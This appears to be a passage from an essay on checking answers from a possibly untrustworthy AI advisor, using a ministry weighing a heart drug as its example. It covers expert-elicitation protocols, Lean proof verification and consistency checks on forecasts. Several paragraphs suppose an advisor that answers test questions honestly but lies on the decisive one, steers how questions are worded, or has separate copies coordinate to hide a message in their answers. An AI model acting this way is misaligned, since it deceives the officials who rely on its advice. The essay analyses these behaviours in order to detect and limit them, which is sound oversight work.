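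Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, checked the method on 33 professional studies. They calculated each expert's weight from some of the test questions and scored the combined forecasts on the rest. Weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 26 of the studies. The performance-weighted forecasts were somewhat less well calibrated but about twice as informative.

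A later analysis by Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2021) covers 530 experts and 580 test questions. Combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights improved estimates by 46% compared with averaging their middle estimates, and weighting the experts by performance raised the improvement to 65%. So most of the gain came from asking experts how uncertain they were and using their answers, although testing them also helped.

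In the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), more effort goes into wording the question. Experts first answer privately, giving a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies in that range. They then see one another's anonymous answers, discuss why they differ, and often find that they interpreted the question differently. Each expert then gives a second private answer, and the organizer combines these second answers.

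Hemming and colleagues (2018) tested the protocol with 76 people in eight groups, who forecast 14 future events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. Pooled judgments almost always beat individual ones, and discussion improved both. The researchers attribute part of that improvement to discussion removing ambiguity from the questions.

A ministry could adopt much of this for an AI advisor that is honest but mistaken. It could ask about drugs whose results will appear next month and see how often the advisor's ranges contain the truth. But an advisor with its own aims could answer every test question perfectly and lie only about the heart drug, if it could tell which question mattered. The discussion stage is riskier still, because it gives such an advisor a say in the wording. Human experts can also have private interests, but they don't usually all share the same one.

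### When a machine has checked the answer

Mathematics shows how far an advisor can still mislead when it can't get away with a false answer. In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, Sarma and Hay (2017) treat mathematical software as a simple oracle limited to one subject. They argue that combining it with proof-checking programs would give safety researchers a concrete problem to work on. A formal proof is one that has passed an exhaustive check, nearly always by computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

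Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step, so officials or mathematicians have to trust the kernel but not whoever wrote the proof. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding bugs in the kernel, and some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an AI do this without being asked, but still built another checker, con-leche, which comes with a proof that it can't accept a false proof.

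*…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, shows how easily the statement of a theorem can go wrong. A short piece of Lean code appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* never equals *c*^*n* for positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the code is false, even though Lean accepts it as well formed.

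This mistake is fairly harmless because nobody can prove a false statement. An error that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the code required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 2, no number would qualify, and Lean would accept a proof of a few lines. Similarly, the claim that the trial harmed no patient with weak kidneys is true because the trial included no such patients.

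### The Riemann hypothesis and two fluid problems

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which would take about 197 days to read at one line per second without stopping.

Mathematicians accepted the proof within a day, largely because nobody had to read it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis more than a year earlier. In that statement, every input at which the Riemann zeta function equals zero has real part one half, except the negative even numbers. The statement also excludes the input 1, where the function is undefined in ordinary mathematics but Lean's library has to assign a value.

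The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and experts had examined it carefully. The Lean and Mathlib communities report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that, after Alpöge's release, they put the statement in a separate file that didn't depend on the new code. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Sutherland (2026) also checked in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, since an extra assumption could have made the theorem trivial.

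People with no part in the proof had set the question in public before the answer arrived, so the AI had no opportunity to adjust the question.

Other theorems are harder to state. According to Xena, one formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an unsolved problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib. An AI system recently proved the classification of finite simple groups, using crucial definitions that take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that the system proved it, since most accidental mistakes would have made it false. This evidence would be weak if somebody had deliberately altered the definitions to make the proof easy.

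A checked proof sometimes proves something other than a paper's main result. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 of those cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who saw the paper and the word "verified" might easily assume that the main result had been checked.

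The two Navier–Stokes results show a subtler problem, because the question itself was official. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and a famous prize problem is whether they can "blow up", giving infinite speeds. In September, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that its system had proved they can. Quanta Magazine reports in *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) that 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof and that Lean checked it.

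The proof uses a carefully designed outside force that pushes on the fluid. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (2026), explains that the official problem statement from 2000 allows such a force in option C, but most experts cared about a fluid without one. A few days before Howlett's article, three mathematicians had proved that OpenAI's method could never work without such a force. Some mathematicians defend the version with a force because every real fluid is subject to forces such as gravity, though the force in the proof is unlike anything in nature.

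On November 20, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released a heavily AI-assisted proof of blowup without an outside force. Tao (2026) describes a different method in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof starts from an approximate solution found by computer and proves that an exact one lies nearby.

Both teams could truthfully answer "yes" to "Can the equations blow up?", and Lean could confirm both proofs. A reader would have to check the theorem statements to learn that the first "yes" concerned a problem many experts found less interesting. Nobody had tried to mislead. The people who wrote the prize question had included an option that turned out to be easier, and a capable system found it.

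A verified answer can also leave people without an explanation. Tao expects mathematicians to need some time to digest the Riemann proof, so they would know that the hypothesis is true well before they understood why. Similarly, a ministry with a perfectly reliable "yes" about a drug might not know which patients it helps.

### Asking the same thing in different words

A ministry can ask its question about the heart drug in several forms and compare the answers, even though it can't reduce the question to a few lines that experts have spent a year checking. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka and colleagues, 2024) gives rules that any coherent set of probabilities must satisfy. Four of them apply to the heart drug as follows.

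| Check | What the ministry asks | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | Will the drug succeed? Will it fail to succeed? | The two chances add up to 100% |
| Paraphrase | The same question in two wordings | The chances are equal |
| Consequence | Will it cut deaths by a tenth? Will it cut deaths at all? | The first chance is no higher than the second |
| And/or | Will it help patients under 75? Those over 75? At least one group? Both? | The first two chances add up to the same total as the last two |

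Paleka and colleagues measure an inconsistency by how much money a trader could make from it. If the advisor gives a 70% chance of success and a 40% chance of failure, a trader can sell it a contract that pays $1 on each outcome, for a total of $1.10. Exactly one contract will pay out, so the trader is certain to keep 10 cents. More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate, which is useful because the ministry can run these checks before it knows whether the drug works.

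The negation check would catch a model that leans toward "no", but the question has to be negated carefully. The opposite of "patients die less often" includes the case where the drug makes no difference. Asking whether patients will die more often leaves out that case, so the advisor's probabilities for the two questions needn't add up to 100%.

Lying is harder when checks connect several facts. Suppose the advisor honestly reports a 40% chance that the drug harms patients with weak kidneys, a 55% chance of success if it does, and an 80% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of success must then be 0.4 × 55% + 0.6 × 80% = 70%. An advisor that claims 90% contradicts its own figures. Even if it denied the kidney risk altogether, the total would rise only to 80%, so it would also have to exaggerate the chance of success without that harm. Each extra false number is another that later evidence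 might expose.

A consistent set of numbers can still be false. The advisor could calculate every answer as if the trial's patients were typical of the ministry's, and the answers would still agree with each other. The checks also can't detect a flaw shared by all the questions. If every question is about deaths, the ministry can get accurate, consistent answers and learn nothing about kidney failure.

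Sending reworded questions to separate copies of the advisor keeps each copy from seeing the others' answers. This works well against errors that depend on the wording, but much less well if the copies share an aim. Their answers may then combine into a harmful message, as with several low-bandwidth oracles. Eight yes-or-no answers have 256 possible patterns. If the ministry decides in advance to record only "all yes", "all no" or "mixed", there are three possible results, and the limit on harm falls from 256 in a million to three in a million.

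Finally, someone other than the advisor can write the questions. This removes the advisor's most powerful way to influence them, as long as the writers haven't used the same advisor to prepare. It also helps if the writers have different interests. The manufacturer will ask about patients under 75, and a patients' group may ask about side effects. The ministry should then put all their questions to the advisor, since choosing among them would again give someone control over what is asked.

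Perhaps none of these people knows that the trial excluded patients with weak kidneys. The ministry could add one general question: "Does the advisor know of a fact that would probably change this decision?" If the answer is "yes", officials can divide the possible subjects into 32 headings and find the right one with five more yes-or-no questions. The exchange has only 33 possible records, one for "no" and one for each heading, so it uses little of the safety allowance. It restores some of an honest advisor's ability to object to a bad question, but an advisor whose goal is to get the drug approved will answer "no".
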